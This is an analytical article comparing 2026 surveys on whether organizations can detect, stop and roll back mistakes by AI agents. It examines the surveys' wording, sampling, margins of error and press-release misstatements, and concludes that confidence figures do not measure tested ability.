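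The percentages for the four answers about what organizations could identify within minutes add up to exactly 100%. This may be a coincidence, but it would also happen if each respondent could choose only one answer, such as the one they could identify fastest. In that case, 25% chose the agent's actions, but we couldn't tell how many of the other 75% could also identify them within minutes.

Many of the executives probably wouldn't carry out a repair themselves, because 45% of the sample were chief executives, finance chiefs, operations chiefs, or heads of compliance or legal. 88% of the organizations were using or piloting agents, so up to 12% of the answers may have been predictions about a technology the organization didn't have.

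If both headline figures cover all 600 executives, at least 12% were very confident they could reverse a failure but not confident they could detect an agent acting outside its approved parameters. They may be right, because an agent can make a mistake while doing what it was approved to do, and a person can notice it. This happened when the shop's agent entered £15 for the kettle.

### What other surveys asked

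*The State of the Agent* (2026), a report by Rubrik's research unit, Rubrik Zero Labs, uses a Wakefield Research survey of 1,625 IT and security leaders. Rubrik sells the "rewind" feature and competes with Veeam. Eighty-eight percent of respondents wanted an "undo" button to roll back an agent's specific actions without a full system reset, and none reported having one. Eighty percent claimed strong or complete oversight of their agents, a figure Rubrik Zero Labs itself considers too high.

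Rubrik also supported a survey by Economist Enterprise, a business-services arm of The Economist Group. It covered 804 business leaders at the level of vice president or above, all from organizations with agents in live systems. According to *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), 30% had robust, fully tested rollback, and 43% had recovery processes that didn't cover every agent or type of incident. Ninety-five percent had targets for recovery time, but nearly half of those targets were informal or loosely defined.

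Keepit, which sells cloud backup, sponsored a survey of more than 300 IT decision-makers. Campus Technology's *Enterprises Say They Are Ready for Agentic AI Failures* reports that 94% were confident their disaster recovery plans covered agentic AI, while 32% tested those plans monthly. *The illusion of control*, by Keepit's security chief, Larsen (2026), adds that 67% claimed full control over agentic AI. Only 28% rated their recovery of data in online software as "optimized", the top level.

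*The State of Agent DLC 2026* (2026) is a report from Harness, which sells a platform for building and releasing software. For the report, Sapio Research surveyed 700 engineers and engineering leaders in July 2026, all from organizations that had taken agents at least as far as a proof of concept. Between 74% and 77% were confident in each of five areas, including testing, security and rollback. Seventy-six percent believed they could disable or roll back a misbehaving agent in under 15 minutes, but 33% had an instant kill switch in production and 39% had automated rollback.

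In December 2026, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) released a survey of 1,754 executives and senior officials whose organizations use agents. GameBusiness.jp's *AIエージェントの問題やニアミス、99％の組織が経験* (2026) details the results. Sixty-five percent said they could stop an agent or revoke its access immediately. Only 6% met all of EY's conditions for a complete set of controls: constant monitoring of most or all agents with audit logs, detection of a runaway agent before it does harm, and a set procedure for stopping and rolling back wrong actions.

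In the smallest study, the analyst firm theCUBE Research and its partner Qualitate interviewed 25 security and resilience practitioners about what their organizations had practiced. Only four of the organizations had rehearsed a response to an AI or agent incident, even partially (SiliconANGLE, *AI cyber resilience and the trust gap*, 2026). Eleven of the 25 practitioners acknowledged gaps in their ability to reconstruct agents' actions across systems (Faye, *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, 2026). The interviews were for a summit whose main program was led by Dell, which sells storage and backup products (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

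### Why the answers range from 94% to zero

| What respondents said | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that recovery plans cover agents | 94% | Keepit |
| Could disable or roll back an agent within 15 minutes | 76% | Harness |
| Could stop an agent or revoke its access immediately | 65% | EY |
| Very confident of isolating and precisely reversing a failure | 40% | Veeam |
| Have automated rollback | 39% | Harness |
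| Have robust, fully tested rollback | 30% | Economist Enterprise |
| Have exercised an AI incident, at least partly | 16% | theCUBE Research |
| Can monitor agents, detect a runaway and follow a rollback procedure | 6% | EY |
| Have an undo button for specific actions | 0% | Rubrik Zero Labs |

The same company could appear ready in some of these surveys and unready in others. It might have a recovery plan that mentions its agent, an administrator who can disable the agent's account, and point-in-time recovery that nobody has tested. It could truthfully report having all three, but it would have to say no if asked whether its rollback was fully tested. It would also have to say no if asked whether it had an undo button, because restoring the database would discard everyone else's work.

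The top of the table mostly reflects plans and beliefs. Nobody may have ever followed the plan, and a tool may not work on the systems the agent changed. Only a test on those systems shows that the company can repair them. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), a separate survey of 202 decision-makers at large US public companies, shows a gap between policy and ability. It found that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% admitted that they couldn't detect unauthorized agents in their own systems.

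EY applied its conditions in order: 26% of organizations met the one on monitoring, 11% also met the one on detection, and 6% met all of them. The last condition requires only a procedure, so even the 6% figure doesn't measure tested ability. It also doesn't show that the other 94% are unable to reverse a mistake, because an organization with an excellent rollback procedure but patchy audit logs would have failed the first condition.

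Wording explains much of Keepit's high figure. Although 94% of respondents were confident that their plans covered agentic AI, 52% had doubts. If the same people answered both questions, at least 46% gave both answers, so "confident" probably included people who were only somewhat confident. At most 48% could have been confident without doubts, which is much closer to Veeam's 40%.

The two Rubrik-backed surveys are harder to reconcile. If 30% of organizations could undo an agent's actions, a random sample of 1,625 would almost certainly include hundreds of them, so chance can't explain a result of zero. Some of the difference may come from organizations that have tested restoring a whole system but can't undo one agent's actions.

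Zero is still a strange result, since it implies that no respondent had a working product of the kind Rubrik sells. Rubrik Zero Labs says in one part of its summary that "nearly all" leaders lack the ability and in another that none had it. Perhaps the question asked whether respondents wanted an undo button without giving them a clear way to say they already had one.

Harness reports a 43-percentage-point gap for rollback, which it gets by subtracting the 33% of organizations with a kill switch from the 76% that were confident. But a kill switch doesn't roll anything back, and the confidence question let respondents count either disabling an agent or rolling it back. If none of the 39% with automated rollback also had a kill switch, 72% would have one or the other, and the gap would be only 4 points. If every organization with a kill switch also had automated rollback, only 39% would have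 either, and the gap would be 37 points. Harness also acknowledges that most organizations have some slower way to reverse a change, such as redeploying code.

Confidence also varies with seniority, but not always in the same direction. In Veeam's survey, 65% of chief executives said their organization had a complete and reliable inventory of its AI, compared with 44% of chief information security officers. In EY's survey, 46% of chief executives said their organization could stop an agent immediately, compared with 67% of other top executives. International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026) led with the chief executives' figure, which makes organizations look less able to stop their agents than EY's overall figure of 65% does.

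### How some figures changed in the retelling

Rubrik's 88% is the share of leaders who want an undo button, but in its press release, Rubrik (2026) misreported it as the share who "lack the ability to roll back agent actions without system disruption". IT Brief UK and Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* repeated the mistake, while Leach reported the figure correctly. By Rubrik Zero Labs' count, 100% lacked an undo button, so the misreported figure understates the shortage.

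Veeam's press release similarly presents a finding about confidence as one about detection. The full report says that confidence in detecting rogue agents was 24% higher at organizations where the security chief was responsible for AI agent risk. The press release says that such organizations were "24% more likely to detect rogue AI behavior", and Campus Technology's *AI Is Moving Faster than Data Trust* repeated this. Veeam did not report whether any organization had detected a rogue agent.

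The increase in confidence may also be due to chance. Security chiefs were responsible at 11% of the organizations, or about 66. If 28% is the baseline and the 24% is a relative increase, about 23 of those 66 were confident instead of the expected 18 or 19. A random sample of 66 would often differ from the average by that much.

Economist Enterprise found that two-thirds of organizations lacked full visibility into their agents. In the same press release, a Rubrik executive said that two-thirds "cannot tell you what their agents did five minutes ago". The finding doesn't establish that stronger claim, because an organization that can see only nine of its ten agents lacks full visibility but may have a perfect record of what those nine did.

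### What the margin of error leaves out

For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people who answered. For 40% of 600, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 600), or about 4 percentage points, which gives a range of 36% to 44%. If researchers drew many random samples of this size and calculated a range for each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share.

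This formula works poorly for very small samples. For theCUBE's four organizations out of 25, it gives a range of about 2% to 30%. The Wilson method, which handles small samples better, gives roughly 6% to 35%. Even if the 25 were a random sample, the share of organizations that have run such an exercise could plausibly be as low as one in fifteen or as high as one in three.

Neither range accounts for bias in who was asked or who agreed to answer. Suppose that among 1,000 leaders, 570 are very confident and 430 aren't. If 10% of the confident leaders answer the survey and 20% of the others do, perhaps because worried people find the topic more interesting, the survey gets 57 confident answers and 86 others. It would report that about 40% are very confident when the true share is 57%. With the same response rates, a sample 100 times larger than Veeam's would shrink the margin of error to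 0.4 points, but the survey would still report about 40%.

The bias could also run the other way, if executives proud of their AI projects are more willing to talk about them. Veeam's report doesn't explain how it found its 600 executives, so readers can't tell which is more likely. People who agreed to theCUBE's interviews on cyber resilience may be better prepared than most. If so, the true share that has rehearsed its response to an AI incident is lower than 16%.

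### Does low confidence mean low ability?

Veeam argues, roughly, that few leaders in its survey are very confident, so few organizations can reverse an agent's failure. This assumes that everyone who gave a lower answer doubted their organization's ability. That assumption is questionable, because careful people may call themselves "somewhat confident" about something they do well, and Veeam would count that answer against their organization.

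We would also have to assume that executives know what their organizations can do. Chief executives and security chiefs differed by 21 points on AI inventories, which suggests that many don't. That gap is larger than chance would easily produce, even with only about 102 people in each group. The two groups came from different organizations, so we can't tell which was right. But unless the organizations also differed a great deal, at least one group was often wrong about its AI inventories, a much simpler matter than whether a repair would work.

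Harness found little sign that organizations confident in their agents' security were better at securing them. Among respondents who were confident that their agents were secure, 88% had experienced an agent-related security event in the previous year, compared with 87% of all respondents. Since three-quarters of the sample were confident, these figures imply a rate of about 84% among the rest.

This isn't conclusive, however, because an organization that monitors its agents closely will notice more events. It might be both safer and more likely to report trouble.

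People can also lose confidence by learning more. Neely reports that in EY's US survey, 92% of organizations that formally reviewed AI projects found problems. A company that has rehearsed a repair and seen it fail twice may rate itself lower than one that has never tried, even though it is better prepared.

The share of organizations that can reverse a failure can't be calculated from Veeam's figures, because Veeam didn't measure how many of the 240 very confident leaders were right or how many of the other 360 work for organizations that could reverse one anyway.

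| Able, among the 240 very confident | Able, among the other 360 | Able overall |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 56% |
| 50% | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% |

Veeam's 40% is compatible with every row. The surveys that compare confidence with controls or results mostly suggest overconfidence, which makes the lower rows more likely than the top one. So most organizations may well be unable to precisely reverse an agent's failure, but the 40% alone doesn't establish that.

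In the company blog post *Organizations Are Confident Their Agents Are Behaving. But They Can't Check*, Harness's head of research suggests asking organizations for evidence rather than how confident they are. For example, he asks when a company's testing gate last blocked a release. A survey about repairs could ask when the organization last reversed an agent's changes, how long that took and how it checked the result.

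### Drills and real recoveries

Another Veeam survey, *Data Trust and Resilience* (2026), covers both confidence and actual recovery, though from attacks rather than agent errors. Of the more than 900 security leaders surveyed, 90% were very or extremely confident that they could recover from a cyber incident within their target time. Victims fully recovered their data in only 28% of ransomware incidents that disrupted operations or encrypted data. On average, ransomware victims recovered 72% of the affected data, according to Channel Post MEA's *Veeam Reveals a Growing Gap Between Cyber Resilience Confidence and Actual Recovery*.

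The gap between the 90% and 28% figures doesn't measure overconfidence, because they cover different things. The 90% is a share of all respondents and concerns recovery time after any cyber incident, while the 28% is a share of serious ransomware incidents and concerns how much data was recovered. The 28% also excludes attacks that companies stopped early, and the companies that suffered serious attacks may have been weaker than average to begin with. Still, many confident organizations must have failed to recover all their data, unless serious ransomware hit almost exclusively the 10% that weren't confident.

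A study by theCUBE Research found something similar. Most organizations rated themselves as strong against NIST's cybersecurity framework, but only 12% said they could recover all their data after an attack (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

It's unclear how well these results apply to agents' mistakes. Ransomware attackers often try to destroy backups, while an agent that enters wrong costs leaves them intact. But ransomware victims know they have been attacked and can usually restore whole systems from before the attack, so they seldom need precise repair. Leaders do seem to regard precise repair as harder. In two Veeam surveys, 90% were confident of ordinary recovery, but only 40% were very confident of reversing an agent's failure precisely. The surveys had different kinds of respondents, though, which may explain part of the difference.

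Simulating attacks often probably helps organizations recover from real ones. In *Cyber Resilience Confidence vs. Capability Gap*, by Dell, which sells recovery products, 61% of organizations that simulated attacks at least monthly had recovered successfully from a real one, compared with 38% of those that tested less often. Organizations that can afford monthly drills probably also have more staff and better backups, so some of the difference may come from money instead of practice.

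EY found a similar result for agents. Among organizations that reported wrong actions by agents, 77% of those with the full set of controls had blocked every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. Organizations with full controls had problems or near misses just as often as the others. EY warns that this is a correlation, and that organizations already doing well with agents may invest more in controls. The figures also cover only stopping wrong actions in time, not repairing them afterwards.

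How often a company tests matters less than what it tests. Larsen writes that only 1% of the organizations in Keepit's survey rarely or never tested their recovery plans, so most of the 68% that don't test monthly still test, but less often. But most of the restores Keepit sees are downloads of a single file. Campus Technology also reports that Keepit's customers restore identity systems, which control who can access what, a quarter as often as office software. A company could retrieve files every week without practicing how to separate an agent's wrong changes from its staff's correct ones.

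### How many organizations have had an incident

Surveys of incidents give high figures, but they count very different things.

| What counted | Share of organizations | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A problem or near miss that needed intervention or correction | 99% | EY |
| A disruptive incident related to agents | 98% | Economist Enterprise |
| A security event related to agents | 87% | Harness |
| An AI incident with material negative effects | 36% | EY's US survey |

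EY's 99% includes near misses, so it is a poor measure of damage. Of the 1,204 respondents who reported wrong actions by agents, 37% said at least one of those actions had taken effect and needed correcting. That is about 445 respondents, or roughly a quarter of the whole sample, whose organizations had to make the kind of repair discussed here. EY didn't measure how serious the mistakes were.

IBM (2026) reported in October that 80% of executives in Europe and the Middle East had seen an AI-related incident reach their board or senior leadership in the past year. The figure comes from a survey of 3,221 executives commissioned by IBM, which sells AI software. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* that these are the executives' own reports, not an independent audit. Of those whose leadership had dealt with an incident,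 40% said their organization had changed its AI governance policy or framework in response. An incident can reach the board because it did great harm or because the company has strict reporting rules, and the 80% figure does not separate the two.

All these figures are shares of organizations, not rates of failure. A company with 1,000 agents and one incident counts the same as a company with two agents and an incident every week.

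### VentureBeat's drop from 75% to 56%

Companies may also show how much they trust agents by what they let agents do without approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on VentureBeat's questions about this in July and August 2026. Among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, the share allowing some production changes without human review, or building systems to allow them within a year, fell from 75% to 56%. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

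The 56% is made up of 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes, though only for certain low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that were working toward it. This fits with theCUBE's interviews, in which none of the 19 organizations with agents in production let them take high-risk actions without a person involved.

VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose whether to take part in the surveys, so neither sample was random, and different people answered each month. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organizations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about 9 points, giving a range of 47% to 65% for August's figure.

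Final purchasing decision-makers also rose from 44% to 53% of the sample. That doesn't explain the drop, because the share fell even further among them, from 88% to 61%. Other differences between the two groups of volunteers might explain some of it.

The drop shouldn't count as evidence that companies got worse at repairing mistakes, because that ability probably didn't change much in one month. If the drop is real, it more likely reflects greater caution, though VentureBeat's data doesn't show the cause. The August respondents had some reason to be cautious. Among those whose organizations test AI before release, 61% said that an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that affected customers within the past year.
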